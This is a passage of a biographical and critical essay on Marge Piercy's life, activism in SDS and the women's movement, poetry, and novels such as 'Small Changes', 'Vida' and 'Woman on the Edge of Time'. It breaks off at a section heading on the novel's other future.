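# Marge Piercy's career as a novelist, poet and activist

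## From Detroit to the New Left, 1936–1970

Marge Piercy (born March 31, 1936) is an American novelist and poet. She has published seventeen novels and about twenty books of poems, most of them shaped by her work in left-wing politics and feminism. She is known in science fiction mainly for *Woman on the Edge of Time* (1976), in which a woman confined to a New York mental hospital visits a future utopia, and *He, She and It* (1991), which pairs the story of a manufactured man with that of the golem, the clay protector of Jewish legend. Her realist novels include *Small Changes* (1973), about women looking for other ways to live, and *Gone to Soldiers* (1987), about the Second World War. Many people who have read none of these novels know her poem "To be of use," which praises work and is often read at the funerals of teachers and union organizers.

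Piercy was already a political organizer when a publisher first accepted one of her books, and critics have long disagreed about whether her politics helps or harms her writing.

### Detroit

Piercy grew up in a working-class part of Detroit that was "black and white by blocks," according to the *Bio* on her website, which her assistant Terry McManus compiled. Her father, Robert Piercy, came from a small town in the soft-coal region of Pennsylvania. He had been out of work for some time when Westinghouse hired him to install and repair heavy machinery. Her mother, Bert Bunnin, had a tenth-grade education. Bert's father, Morris, was a union organizer who was murdered while organizing bakery workers.

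Piercy once told the *New York Times Book Review* that in Detroit "you see class so clearly." The reference entry *Piercy, Marge 1936–* quotes the rest of her answer, which describes the indifference of the rich, racism, and a working class "pitted against itself." Her own place in these divisions was confusing. Her father, who was raised Presbyterian but observed no religion, told her that she was not Jewish. Her mother would wait until he had gone to work and tell her that of course she was. Horowitz recounts this from Piercy's essays in *Marge Piercy*, an encyclopedia entry for the Jewish Women's Archive. The neighborhood's antisemitic bullies were sure she was Jewish. In *At Home With Marge Piercy* (2019), Piercy told the Jewish magazine *Moment* that people in Detroit lumped Jews and blacks together, and that she did not find out she was white until her family spent time in Baltimore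 and she went to a segregated high school there. She supposed that the school did not know she was Jewish.

Piercy's Jewishness came mostly from her maternal grandmother, Hannah, a rabbi's daughter from a Lithuanian shtetl who was Orthodox, spoke Yiddish and lived with the family for half of each year. Hannah gave her the Hebrew name Marah. She also grieved in front of her for relatives the Nazis had murdered, and at ten Piercy vowed that she would always remain Jewish. Horowitz also connects Piercy's political commitment with the Holocaust, which made it clear to her that one had to act. Hannah and Bert were both storytellers. They told many of the same stories, Piercy recalls, "but always the stories came out differently," which was good training for a novelist who would often use several points of view in one book. In *He, She and It*, a grandmother tells the story of the golem.

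Piercy credits her mother, Bert, with making her a poet. Bert read voraciously and urged her daughter to read, observe sharply and remember what she observed. Halfway through grade school, Piercy nearly died of German measles and then caught rheumatic fever. Miserable, she took refuge in books.

Piercy dates her serious writing to the year she was fifteen. Hannah died that year, and the rabbi's words at the funeral angered Piercy because they had nothing to do with Hannah or her hard life. A friend whose pimp had hooked her on heroin died of an overdose. Piercy's parents sold their little asbestos house to a black doctor, and a white next-door neighbor poisoned her cat in revenge. In her 2017 interview with PEN America, the culprit was a boy who had been her on-and-off boyfriend; in *Moment*, it was "the white neighbors on one side." The two accounts may describe the same household. The family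 then moved to a larger house, where her mother took in roomers and Piercy had, for the first time, a room with a door that shut.

Piercy has often said that she began writing because lives like those around her did not appear in her schoolbooks or on television. The account has become rather neat with retelling, but the first piece of fiction she remembers writing supports it. It was about a couple who rented a room from her parents and the woman's devastation after a miscarriage.

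### The University of Michigan and the Hopwood Awards

Piercy left home at seventeen for the University of Michigan, on a scholarship that paid her tuition. She was the first in her family to go to college. She did well in examinations but found other parts of college life painful. She blames the Freudian ideas that educated people took for granted in the 1950s, under which a young woman with her ambitions and sexuality was considered aberrant. At eighteen she performed an abortion on herself, an experience she later used in the novel *Braided Lives* (1982).

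The scholarship did not cover her living costs, so the Hopwood Awards mattered. Avery Hopwood, a popular playwright who graduated from Michigan in 1905, left the university a fifth of his estate to encourage "the new, the unusual, and the radical" in student writing, according to the University of Michigan's *About the Hopwood Program*. The entry *Piercy, Marge 1936–* lists awards for Piercy only in 1956 and 1957, but Beldo (1996), in *Past 'U' Hopwood Award winners become world-famous authors*, counted four between 1954 and 1957. The University of Michigan's official list of winners supports Beldo's count.

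| Year | Contest | Entry | Prize |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1954 | Freshman poetry | "Eight Poems" | $20 |
| 1956 | Minor fiction | "Five Stories" | $200 |
| 1956 | Minor poetry | "Short Minute After Noon" | $300 |
| 1957 | Major poetry | "Poems of Emotion and Circumstance" | $500 |

Piercy remembers that Hopwood money spared her from working during her senior year, which is consistent with the $500 she won the spring before. Another Hopwood, presumably the last, allowed her to go to France after graduation. She won that last prize in the major contests, which were open only to seniors and graduate students. *Cowley Audience Includes 23 Hopwood Winners* (1957), a report in The Michigan Daily, lists "Marjorie Piercy, '57" as the only undergraduate among three winners for poetry.

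About four-fifths of Piercy's prize money was for poems. Publishers later accepted a book of her poetry two years before they accepted a novel. She received her B.A. in 1957 and, on a fellowship, an M.A. from Northwestern University in 1958.

### Chicago and the rejected novels

In 1958 Piercy married Michel Schiff, a French Jewish physicist who had been active against France's war in Algeria, and went with him to France. (*Moment* reports that the couple protested the Vietnam War together, which seems inconsistent with a marriage that ended in 1959.) By her account Schiff was kind, but he expected a conventional wife and saw her writing as a hobby, and she left him.

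She then lived in Chicago, divorced at twenty-three and very poor. She worked part-time as a secretary, a switchboard operator, a department-store clerk and an artists' model, and from 1960 to 1962 she taught at Indiana University's campus in Gary. She took part in the civil rights movement as, in her words, a "foot soldier" (*Piercy, Marge*, Representative Poetry Online). These were the hardest years of her adult life. Others considered her a failure because she was divorced, and gave her no recognition as a writer.

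By then she knew she wanted her fiction to have a political dimension, with the French novelist and philosopher Simone de Beauvoir as her model. She also wanted to write about women like those she knew, who were working-class and much more complicated than other people took them to be. But she could not yet write this fiction to her own satisfaction, or sell it. Publishers rejected her first six novels. Horowitz attributes this to their reluctance to take on feminist content, and Piercy came to much the same view. However, her website also describes the Chicago years as a time when she was still learning to produce the work she imagined, so some of the novels may have been rejected for reasons other than their feminist content.

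In 1962 she married Robert Shapiro, a computer scientist, and over the next few years they lived in Cambridge, San Francisco and Boston. She gave up teaching in 1963 to write full-time. While trying to publish another novel, she concluded that its feminist viewpoint was one of the obstacles, so she gave *Going Down Fast* a male viewpoint character. A publisher accepted the book in 1968, and it came out the next year. She suspects that it sold largely because it had a man at the center and little of what she calls women's consciousness.

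She may be right, but there is no way to test it. Her position had also changed in other ways by 1968. A university press had accepted her first collection of poems in 1966 and published it in 1968, so an editor reading *Going Down Fast* was no longer reading an unknown writer.

The novel is about a neighborhood under demolition and the young artists who live there. Anna Levinowitz, a Jewish teacher, watches wreckers pull down her childhood home. With the outer wall gone, the pale blue rooms stand "nude to the passerby," and Anna feels "a dart of shame," though she has done nothing to be ashamed of. Other people's decision about property has made her ashamed of herself, which is roughly what Piercy meant when she spoke of seeing class clearly.

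Sexual politics enters the novel when Anna's lover pinches her while she is cooking his dinner. The critic Sue Walker took the scene as an example of how often Piercy's men see their relations with women as "taming and dominating." Piercy had set out to make the book less feminist, but a reader who didn't know its history would be unlikely to guess this. The male viewpoint seems to have changed how the story was presented without removing Anna's experience from it.

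### Students for a Democratic Society

When a publisher accepted *Going Down Fast*, Piercy was writing only when she wasn't doing political work. She and Shapiro had been living in Boston when the Vietnam War began to trouble them both, and she started making frequent trips back to Ann Arbor, home of an early chapter of Students for a Democratic Society (SDS). She put organizing first from 1965 until her health collapsed in 1969.

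SDS was the main organization of the New Left, the loose movement of students and young adults in the 1960s against racism, the Vietnam War and corporate power. Kirkpatrick Sale, who never belonged to SDS, spent more than three years interviewing former members and reading its archives for his detailed account, *SDS* (1973). The organization took its name in 1960 and built student support for the sit-ins against segregation in the South. Its Port Huron Statement of 1962 gave discontented students a political analysis, and several hundred members then went to live and organize in the poor districts of a dozen cities. SDS was the first group to mobilize Americans against the Vietnam War on any scale, and it later campaigned against the draft and military research in universities.

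Sale divides the history of SDS into phases, including "resistance" from 1965 to 1968 and "revolution" from 1968 to 1970. Piercy was a member from 1965 to 1969, through the first of these phases and part of the second. She belonged to SDS when it was at its largest, with its national office claiming 80,000 chapter members by November 1968.

Most SDS members were students, but Piercy was twenty-nine when she and Shapiro moved to Brooklyn in the spring of 1965, so she organized off campus. She started a Brooklyn chapter of Movement for a Democratic Society (MDS), the wing of SDS for adults no longer at a university, and in 1967 she became an organizer with the SDS regional office in New York. Regional offices published newsletters, held conferences and coordinated nearby chapters, as Sale describes in the chapter *Fall 1968*. Local radicals could also drop in, and the New York office became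 the headquarters of a new group for teachers. The regional offices had little money, and Sale judged them too weak to mobilize many people who were not already militant.

Her other work was power structure research, which means tracing who controls corporations, agencies and governments, and how they are connected. A researcher might check whether a bank's directors were also university trustees or worked in a government department. Piercy researched the CIA and helped to found the North American Congress on Latin America (NACLA), which was formed in 1966 to do this kind of research on American business and government in Latin America. Sale credits SDS with exposing the ties between universities and the government, and students needed such research to learn about defense contracts before they could campaign against them. Piercy again used what she had learned about corporate power when she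 wrote *He, She and It*, in which companies have taken over governing.

The FBI and CIA both kept files on Piercy, which she later obtained under the Freedom of Information Act. She found the CIA's far more accurate than the FBI's, which she called "mostly fiction" and thought came from informants who wrote reports for money.

Sale names Piercy, alongside Tom Hayden and Todd Gitlin, among thirteen examples of the "leaders and thinkers" SDS produced. Four of the thirteen are women. The list is good evidence of her standing in the movement, since Sale had no stake in her reputation and wrote before *Woman on the Edge of Time* had made her widely known. But it doesn't confirm the details of her work. The accounts of the Brooklyn chapter, the hours and the CIA research come from Piercy herself, and when Sale gives examples of who worked in the regional offices in the autumn of 1968, he names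 Jeff Jones and Martin Kenner for New York.

The two accounts of the movement's decline support each other. Piercy remembers a close, warm community that split into warring factions while violent provocateurs infiltrated it, and a sense of futility because the war went on. Sale describes how the regular members had to win back the New York office from Progressive Labor, a disciplined communist party whose members had joined SDS. He also gives an example of the futility. For the presidential election of November 1968, SDS called a national student strike and printed fifty thousand copies of a newspaper whose back page doubled as a poster with the message that its power was in the street. The strike closed no schools. In New York, where the police had arrested more than a hundred people beforehand, no more than six hundred came to the rally.

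### *Dance the Eagle to Sleep*

Piercy wrote her second published novel in the early mornings. She was at work by six-thirty, before anyone else was awake, and then spent the rest of the day and evening on politics.

*Dance the Eagle to Sleep* (1970) was Piercy's first science fiction, according to the entry *Piercy, Marge* in The Encyclopedia of Science Fiction. The novel is set in a near-future United States with a nearly totalitarian government. Young rebels, many still in high school, try to set up a loving, communistic society of their own within the government's reach, but the authorities crush it.

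Piercy had to invent little of this. In October 1968 SDS resolved to recruit in high schools, and by the end of that school year protests had affected nearly a fifth of the country's secondary schools. Sale also lists the informers, police "Red Squads" and computerized files on millions of citizens that the state had been building up in response. Piercy imagined both sides continuing for a few more years. She had also experienced the violence herself. Police had gassed her several times at demonstrations, and fellow demonstrators had rescued her whenever officers tried to get her into a van.

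The novel is more interesting as a judgment on the movement than as a forecast. Piercy was still an organizer when she wrote it, and she sympathizes with what the rebels want, above all with their attempt to live differently at once instead of waiting for a revolution. But she shows that a community like theirs inside a hostile state lasts only as long as the state allows. This was a bleak thing for an SDS organizer to write at a time when the group's leaders were telling students they would soon be a national power. When Piercy next imagined a good society at length, in *Woman on the Edge of Time*, she set it in 2137.

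On March 6, 1970, a bomb accidentally exploded in a Greenwich Village townhouse, killing three members of the Weathermen, the faction that was by then nearly all that remained of SDS. Sale treats the explosion as the end of SDS. Piercy had already moved to the women's movement, largely because of how the men of the New Left treated the women who worked beside them.

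## Feminism, poetry and realist novels, 1969–1989

### "The Grand Coolie Damn"

Piercy explained the break in her essay "The Grand Coolie Damn." It first appeared in the radical magazine *Leviathan* in November 1969, according to *Essays and Reviews*, the list of her short prose on her website. Robin Morgan reprinted it the next year in *Sisterhood Is Powerful*, a widely read anthology of the women's liberation movement. The essay's title puns on the Grand Coulee Dam and "coolie," an insulting word for a low-paid Asian laborer.

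Hayden and King (1965), two women in the civil rights movement, had made a similar complaint in *A Kind of Memo*. They described a "common-law caste system" that determined who cleaned the house where volunteers lived, who did the secretarial work and who spoke for the group. They wrote mildly, for friends, and thought they had almost no chance of starting a movement about it. By the time Piercy wrote, that movement existed, but she wanted to know why women on the left were worse off than before.

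Piercy starts "The Grand Coolie Damn" with labor. She describes the New Left as a small economy in which a man's wealth is the number of people whose work he can direct. Members earn prestige instead of money, and some also get a little power because they can force others out of a group or arrange for every message to pass through them. She calls the most successful of these men "machers," Yiddish for big operators. They speak in public for an organization while unpaid workers, most of them women, do its research, typing and mailing. A macher glances over a leaflet, adds the fashionable phrase of the week and later says that he made the leaflet. Piercy grants that quiet men become invisible too, and that without women these men would have to do much of the drudgery themselves.

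Speaking up at meetings rarely helped. Piercy remembers a young woman at a council who was well read, militant and a good speaker. Many of the issues she spoke on carried, but nobody who described the meeting afterwards mentioned her. Piercy thinks the woman would have had much more influence if she had been sleeping with one of the leaders, because she would then have been at the small gatherings where policy really originated.

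Men also used sex to hire and fire. A man could bring a woman into an organization by sleeping with her and remove her by stopping, and because nobody would publicly mention the relationship, nobody could object to the dismissal. Piercy had worked on a staff that was two-thirds women under one macher. Whenever the women were close to an alliance on something that mattered, he would openly pursue one or another of them until he was again the center of attention. He also persuaded each woman to talk about the others, then repeated the remarks when they would do the most damage. This is the best passage in the essay because it shows in detail how one man could keep control of a majority.

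Piercy distinguishes the male supremacist from the male liberal. The supremacist sits with his feet on his desk, points to a poster of a Vietnamese woman with a rifle and tells a woman he will believe she is a revolutionary when she looks like that. The liberal has learned the language of women's liberation. Because he listens, he gets better work out of women, which in Piercy's view makes him the more efficient exploiter. A woman who works with him may be his equal in private but his servant in front of other leaders, and she can take years to see that the public arrangement is the real one.

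She also criticizes herself. At first she valued women's liberation mainly as a way to recruit women whom other issues did not reach. She saw that it was about her only after two more years of "getting used and purged." Using a racial slur, she likens herself to a slave with privileges in the master's house. She had watched leaders treat other women worse than they treated her, but had protested only in private and never enough to anger them.

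Men told Piercy that women's oppression was minor compared with that of black people and colonized peoples. She answers that half of those people are women, and that the argument reminds her of her mother telling her to eat her mush because the Chinese were starving. She concludes that trying to persuade the men is a waste of time. For the next few years women should work "as if we were essentially all the Movement there is," and make alliances later on the basis of their own politics. Since women were not free anywhere, she argues, they would have to invent what they wanted. Piercy tried to do this in her 1976 utopian novel.

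Piercy names SDS and compares its chapters at Ivy League schools to fraternities. But she doesn't name the men she accuses or the staff she worked on, so her stories are hard to check. However, Hayden and King had met much the same division of work in a different movement, and Sale counted Piercy among the leaders of SDS, so she was not a disappointed outsider. Her claim that things had become worse since 1967 is weaker. She blames government repression for making activists harder and less interested in one another, but women who had just learned to notice such treatment may also have been reporting more of it.

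### Consciousness-raising and Cape Cod

Piercy (2011) recalls in her introduction to the reissue of *Vida* that for the next decade she worked only with women and on women's issues. In *An Interview with Marge Piercy* (Templin, 2004), she listed organizing consciousness-raising groups among her political jobs. In these groups a few women would take a subject such as housework or sex, speak about it from their own lives and look for what their stories had in common. A problem that each had blamed on her own failings might turn out to be shared, and might then have a political cause. Chicago Review's *The Women's Press Collective 1969–1977* calls the groups the "creative engine" of the feminist movement because some of the movement's most influential writing came out of them.

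Piercy left New York because of her lungs. She had chronic bronchitis after being gassed by police and smoking since she was twelve or thirteen. In *Providing a Haven*, an interview in Artful Dodge, she recalls that a doctor who treated activists for free told her she would be dead in two or three years. She never smoked again, but then she caught pneumonia. When the city issued pollution warnings, she had to drive to Montauk Point, at the far end of Long Island, and stay there until she could breathe in New York again.

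Piercy moved to Cape Cod in 1971, according to the Poetry Foundation, and settled in the village of Wellfleet, where land was cheap. She had always lived in the middle of cities. The hillside by her house was eroding and she had to plant it to hold the soil, so she taught herself gardening through books and practice. She remained politically active, and from 1973 to 1976 she was a consultant to the Lower Cape Women's Center, one of many such posts listed in *Piercy, Marge 1936–*.

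### *Small Changes* and the charge of polemic

Piercy wrote *Small Changes* (1973) for women who would never join a consciousness-raising group. She called the novel an attempt to produce "the equivalent of a full experience" of such a group in fiction.

The novel has two heroines. Beth, who is shy and working-class, is preparing for her wedding when the book begins. She runs away from a controlling husband, finds the women's movement and falls in love with a woman. Miriam Berg is middle-class, confident and a gifted mathematician who moves into computer science. She has long affairs with two men, Phil and Jackson, and then gives up her doctorate for marriage. The publisher's description in Penguin Random House's *Small Changes* (1997) notes the irony that Miriam wants the life Beth has just escaped.

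The reader compares Beth's and Miriam's lives as women in a group would have compared their own aloud. The two differ in class, education and temperament, so their personalities are not enough to explain why similar things happen to both. Miriam gradually discovers this. *Small Changes by Marge Piercy* (Parsons, 2023) quotes a passage in which talking to other women about her life "healed her guilt at not pleasing her men utterly." These conversations also make it harder for her to stay friends with men.

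Reviewers took the novel seriously, but many objected to its rhetoric. Margaret Ferrari wrote in *America* that it contained "not a good, even tolerable man," and that the three main men were "stereotyped monsters," although she found the book absorbing. Richard Todd of the *Atlantic* admired the social reporting and the story but thought the novel lacked "an adequate sense of the oppressor." He suspected that Piercy knew she was squeezing the mystery out of life and that her "polemical urge" had won.

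Piercy replied that people call a book political when they disagree with it. She told the interviewer Karla Hammond that a typical affluent white male reviewer would not treat a Norman Mailer novel as political the way he would one by the feminist Kate Millett, though both make assumptions about men and women. "The defense of the status quo is as political as an attack on it," she said. She is right about the double standard, but Todd and Ferrari were also complaining about flat characters, which conservative novels can have too. She answered that complaint better thirty years later, when she told Templin that she had "great empathy" for many of her male characters and gave Phil as an example.

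Ferrari's version of the charge seems exaggerated. Jackson teaches Miriam to choose cloth by the way it lies on her body, "when she stood, when she sat, when she moved." He pays her close, even tender attention while remaking her to his own taste. He resembles the male liberal of "The Grand Coolie Damn" more than a monster, and it is easy to see why Miriam stays. The ending also counts against the idea that Piercy let her politics dictate the story, since a propagandist for women's liberation would probably not leave Miriam a virtual prisoner in her home and Beth a fugitive from the law.

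Todd has the stronger case. Piercy shows what the men do to Beth and Miriam more fully than why they do it, probably because of her plan for the book. Men did not belong to consciousness-raising groups, and the members knew each other's husbands only from what their wives said. A novel modeled on such a group will tend to have vivid women and men who are shown mostly through their effects on women. This suited readers who needed such a group, but it is still a weakness in a realist novel.

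The weakness is plainer in *Fly Away Home* (1984), about a television cook whose marriage breaks up. Her husband turns out to be both a sexist and one of the property profiteers damaging Boston's ethnic neighborhoods, which too conveniently makes him her personal and political enemy. Jeanne McManus, in the *Washington Post*, thought that politics sometimes took precedence over characterization in the novel.

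### *Vida* and *Braided Lives*

In *Vida* (1980) Piercy returned to the New Left and imagined the life she might have had if she had stayed in it. Vida Asch, once a star of the antiwar movement, has lived underground for years because of her part in a bombing. The story moves between the 1960s and the autumn of 1979, when her marriage is ending, her mother is dying and her group has lost most of its support. Walton (2011), in *Living with our history*, calls it "an intensely nested book," because Vida keeps remembering the past even in the sections set in the present.

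Piercy had friends who went underground, and she still remembers seeing their faces on wanted posters in a post office. She thinks her growing feminism saved her from joining them. The character Vida shares some of Piercy's traits but does go underground. Lary (2012), in *Vida in Bitch Magazine*, thinks Vida reflects a contradiction of the antiwar movement, in which even many of the women put feminist issues second.

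Piercy's knowledge of fugitives shows in small details. The novel opens with Vida at dinner with Hank, an acquaintance who is producing an oral history of the sixties and has also compiled a diet cookbook for supermarkets. She has not eaten so well in weeks. She has to keep smiling, as if on a bad date, and remind him to call her Cynthia, a name she uses with people she doesn't quite trust and not the one on her current papers.

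Elinor Langer, in the *New York Times Book Review*, complained that Piercy gave "no perspective" on all this and took for granted why the characters opposed the war and what they thought they were entitled to do about it. Yet Langer also praised the book's tight construction and "artful intensity," and wrote that Piercy, almost alone among her American contemporaries, was "radical and writer simultaneously." The two judgments are compatible because Piercy stays so close to her characters, who after ten years in hiding no longer explain to each other why they are there. This closeness makes the novel more suspenseful but leaves less room for argument.

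In her 2011 introduction, Piercy insists that her fugitives are not terrorists, because they attacked institutions and took care to hurt no one. She distinguishes them from the bombers who killed Robert Fassnacht, a researcher, at the University of Wisconsin in 1970, and says those bombers were outside any group she knew. But they also attacked an institution, an army mathematics center. Her distinction is based on what bombers intend, which did not prevent Fassnacht's death.

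*Braided Lives* (1982) is set earlier, in Detroit and Ann Arbor in the 1950s. PM Press's page for a later edition describes it as her most autobiographical novel. Jill Stuart, like Piercy, gets away from home on a scholarship. She and her college friends all swear they will not live like their mothers, and most of them fail. Her cousin Donna marries a man who secretly punctures her diaphragm because he thinks she should have a child. Donna has an illegal abortion and bleeds to death. A psychiatrist rapes another friend, Theo, and has her committed to an institution.

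Katha Pollitt admired the novel but noted that Jill and her friends suffer "every possible social cruelty and male treachery, usually more than once." None of it is far-fetched. PM Press' *What Life Was Like Before Roe v. Wade in 7 Books* (2019) reports that botched abortions caused seventeen percent of deaths related to pregnancy and childbirth in 1965. The novel may contain so many troubles because Piercy had heard about far more of them than most people do. In *Partisan Review*, Piercy (1974) recalled that people in trouble came to her because they assumed she would know the abortionist, and compared herself to "a crazy bank" where they left things they didn't want. She gave most of the troubles she had heard about to Jill's circle of friends.

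Activism had brought Piercy beatings, hate mail and physical collapse, but she would not have exchanged the worst of it for the isolation of the fifties. She wrote that believing society distributed money and power wrongly in those years was like trying to read a poem aloud in a stadium during a football game.

### *Gone to Soldiers*

Piercy's Second World War novel, *Gone to Soldiers* (1987), is set on three continents and became a *New York Times* bestseller. The narration moves among ten characters, six women and four men, including a merchant seaman, a code breaker in Washington, a woman who flies military aircraft and a Jewish girl in occupied France. Each character sees only part of the war, and the reader combines their perspectives to understand the whole.

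Piercy told Templin that changing viewpoints was a risk, because readers stay with a novel partly by identifying with a character, and each change may break that attachment. She kept to one viewpoint in *Braided Lives* and in *Fly Away Home*, the latter because it is about a wife learning who her husband is. The war was too large for one viewpoint. Using several also partly answers Todd's old objection. Duvey, the seaman, is one of the men Piercy mentions when she defends her male characters, and here the reader shares his thoughts instead of relying on a woman's account of him.

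### Useful poems

The research for *Gone to Soldiers* also led to poems, which form a section of *Available Light* (1988). That book was Piercy's tenth collection, not counting one she shared with three other poets.

Piercy writes free verse, which has no regular meter or rhyme scheme and instead makes patterns with line breaks, repeated words and the rhythms of speech. She had won her student prizes with a different kind of poetry. At Michigan, she told Artful Dodge, she learned that poems should be formal, ornate and preferably about art one had seen in Europe, and she tried to write that way, although she was "the wrong sex," Jewish and working-class. Then in Chicago she heard Allen Ginsberg read. She did not want to imitate him, but he wrote as a Jew and a political person, out of his own life, and she realized that she had done the same in high school and had let herself be talked out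 of it at college.

Kirkus Reviews' *Breaking Camp by Marge Piercy* praised her first book, published in 1968, for its toughness and for showing "no rebellion nor wonder at her special role" as a woman. She rebels openly in *To Be of Use* (1973), where she accuses the men who run society of inventing agribusiness and poisoning the rivers. *The Moon Is Always Female* (1980) became a classic of the feminist movement. It includes "For the young who want to," in which she tells beginning writers that other people will discover their talent after they succeed, and that until then there is the work. She began writing poems about gardening and the tides after she moved to Cape Cod, and she dates a strong ecological sense in her poetry from *Stone, Paper, Knife* (1983).

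In the introduction to *Circles on the Water* (1982), a selection from her earlier books, Piercy wrote that she wanted poems to be "useful." She hoped readers would find poems that spoke for them, put them up on the bathroom wall and remember bits of them in hard moments. She told *Artful Dodge* that "poems can't change things" and that only political work can. But a poem can give people words for something they already half think, which is close to what happened when women compared their lives in a consciousness-raising group.

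"To be of use" begins with people who "jump into work head first" and swim until they look like seals, at home in the water. The second stanza compares workers to oxen and water buffalo straining in mud, and three of its four lines begin with "who," which slows the sentence to the animals' pace. In the third, people pass bags along a row at harvest, and Piercy contrasts them with "parlor generals." She then calls the world's work "common as mud" and treats the mud as clay, which crumbles if the work is botched but can become a jar for oil or corn if it is done well. We now keep such jars in museums, although they were made to be used. The poem ends by comparing a person's need for "work that is real" to a pitcher's need for water.

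The "parlor generals" in Piercy's poem "To Be of Use" are the machers, or big shots, of her essay "The Grand Coolie Damn." In the essay she had complained that the movement gave no honor to the people who did its work, and in the poem she honors them. But she leaves out the question of who profits, which she had also raised in the essay. The poem contains no bosses and nobody who takes the credit, so an employer could hang it in a staff room as comfortably as a union could read it at a funeral. This makes the poem less politically sharp than the essay, but it must also be part of the reason so many people have found it useful.

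In the *New York Times Book Review*, Margaret Atwood credited Piercy with "the double vision of the utopian." She meant that Piercy keeps in mind how people might live with one another and with nature, which makes the present look unacceptable by comparison.

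## "Woman on the Edge of Time", 1976

In *Woman on the Edge of Time*, Piercy attempted the inventing she had called for in "The Grand Coolie Damn." In an essay that *Piercy, Marge 1936–* quotes, she wrote that her "first intent" was "to create an image of a good society," cooperative, gentle and playful, "the result of a full feminist revolution." But she set the main story in New York's mental hospitals in the 1970s, and the reader sees the good society only when one of the patients can escape to it.

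### Connie Ramos

Consuelo (Connie) Ramos is a Mexican American woman in her late thirties who lives alone on welfare in El Barrio, a largely Puerto Rican part of New York. As the novel opens, her niece Dolly arrives at her door with a bloody face. Dolly's pimp, Geraldo, has beaten her, and he follows her in with a doctor to force her to have an abortion. Connie breaks a bottle across Geraldo's face and ends up in Bellevue Hospital, labeled "violent." Nobody there believes her account. She thinks of her commitment as a truce between two men "over the bodies of their women."

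Summaries often simplify Connie's history of commitment. The Encyclopedia of Science Fiction merges her two commitments into one, saying she was confined after a false accusation of abusing her daughter. *Woman on the Edge of Time, by Marge Piercy* (Allbery, 2019) separates them. The first came some time before the novel begins, when the police had arrested the man Connie loved and, overwhelmed, she hit her daughter. The authorities took the girl away permanently. The second came after Connie hit a pimp with a bottle. The book is better because Piercy didn't make Connie blameless. With the violence against her daughter on her record, the pimp's word easily outweighs hers.

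From Bellevue she goes to a state hospital. On her first stay she had feared the other patients, but now she knows that "it was the staff she must watch out for." From the Heart of Europe's *Woman on the Edge of Time & He, She and It* reproduces a passage in which she can flush pills away but can't avoid liquid Thorazine, a strong tranquilizer, and the staff inject her when she fights the dose. A patient who wants to leave has to act as though she is recovering, by speaking up in group therapy, though not too much and never about the staff, and by volunteering to clean up after incontinent patients.

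Luciente, a visitor from the year 2137, makes contact with Connie's mind and teaches her to travel mentally to the village of Mattapoisett, in Massachusetts. Doctors choose Connie for an experiment to control violent behavior by implanting electrodes in patients' brains. The prospect terrifies her, but it also means a move to a less secure hospital, where, as Nose in Book's *Book review* (2025) points out, she sees a chance to run. Her escape fails. Skip, a suicidal patient whom the doctors treat before her, kills himself afterwards. Then they operate on Connie. She steals poison and murders doctors running the experiment, and the authorities send her back to the state hospital.

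The novel is told from Connie's point of view until the end, when it switches to extracts from her case file, written in the hospital's language. The file even lists her two years of college as a year and three months. The novelist Jo Walton, in Reactor's *Face or vase?* (2009), calls this heartbreaking.

### How Mattapoisett works

Mattapoisett disappoints Connie at first. She expects towers but finds small buildings, vegetable gardens, cows, bicycles and washing on a line, much like the poor Mexican village where she grew up. The people have no money and own things in common. They build houses from salvaged material because their ancestors used up so much else. Yet they wear small computers on their wrists, watch holograms and travel in floating public vehicles.

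They decide which machines to have by asking what work people would rather not do. Machines dig the mines and sew the comforters. Luciente asks who would want to crawl through tunnels breathing rock dust. People keep the work they find worth doing, and children learn by sharing in it. Brown (2026), in the essay *What person thinks person knows*, dwells on a scene in which Connie asks why some children weeding a garden are not in school. Luciente tells her that this is school. An old man is showing the children how to recognize a legume by its leaves. They can all read by about four, but their elders think that knowledge "has to be tried out all the time" against what people need.

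The villagers make decisions locally and slowly. Brown describes a council meeting about whether to clear some forest for crops. Some villagers say they still import too much food. Others answer that the forest has not recovered from earlier clearing and that its trees protect the water table. Neither side wins the argument, and they agree to ask a grain grower from a nearby town how to get more from the fields they already have.

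The language has changed too. People say "person" instead of "he" and "she," and "per" instead of "him," "her" and "his." In *A Review of Woman on the Edge of Time*, the psychologist Nancy Henley (1977) noticed that a reader keeps trying to work out each character's sex, cannot do it from the grammar, and finds it hard to think about the character without knowing it.

Villagers still quarrel, fall ill, go mad and die. When Connie complains that a century and a half should have cured some of this, Luciente answers that "some problems you solve only if you stop being human." If two people cannot get along, they hold a "worming," where they must talk it through in front of everyone. The novelist Ruthanna Emrys, in Reactor's *Coming Home to Mouth-of-Mattapoisett* (2022), admires how Piercy shows people misusing even these customs, disguising personal feuds in the language of progress, and how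 the village responds.

### What women give up

Mattapoisett's most important machine is the "brooder," an artificial womb in which all babies grow. It does work that many women wanted to do themselves. No child is genetically related to the people who raise it. Each has three parents, men or women, all called mothers, and men can breastfeed. The three mothers are not one another's lovers, so a love affair that ends badly does not break up a child's family.

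Connie is horrified to see a man nurse a baby, and thinks that women have let men take "the last remnants of ancient power, those sealed in blood and in milk." She hates the people of this future, whom she calls "bottleborn monsters of the future" in a passage from *Woman on the Edge of Time* quoted by Grayman14 (2016). Luciente explains that during their long revolution women gave up birth, the one power they had always had, in return for nobody having power over anyone else. As long as only women bore children, she says, they could not be men's equals, and men would not learn to be tender.

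Piercy explains her reasons more clearly in *Why Speculate on the Future?*, an essay about feminist utopias. She writes that she cannot think of a utopia by a woman in which a mother is solely responsible for her children. She describes the isolation of a woman left alone after a birth with "a stranger," a baby who demands everything at the top of its lungs. Connie's story shows what that isolation can lead to. She was grieving, poor and raising her daughter alone when she hit the girl once and lost custody of her. In Mattapoisett, a child whose mother breaks down still has two other mothers and a village.

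Connie is the hardest person to persuade, though her experience is also the best argument for the change. The state has taken her child, and Luciente is asking her to approve of a world where nobody would have borne that child. Piercy lets Connie stay outraged for a good while before she accepts the idea. The bargain also works only if everyone else keeps it. If women in Connie's New York gave up childbirth, they would lose their one power while men, doctors and welfare officials kept theirs.

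The same machine has separated race from culture. The villagers deliberately mix genes and have increased the share of dark-skinned people. Each village chooses a culture to maintain, such as a Native American culture or that of black Harlem, and its members are of every color. Walton found this wholly positive in the 1980s but by 2009 was uneasy about it and wondered what the change had been like for the first generation. This is the weakest part of Piercy's design, because a culture that people can join by moving to another village has lost much of what made it matter to those who inherited it, and the novel spends far less time on that loss than on Connie's grief over birth.

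### The other future

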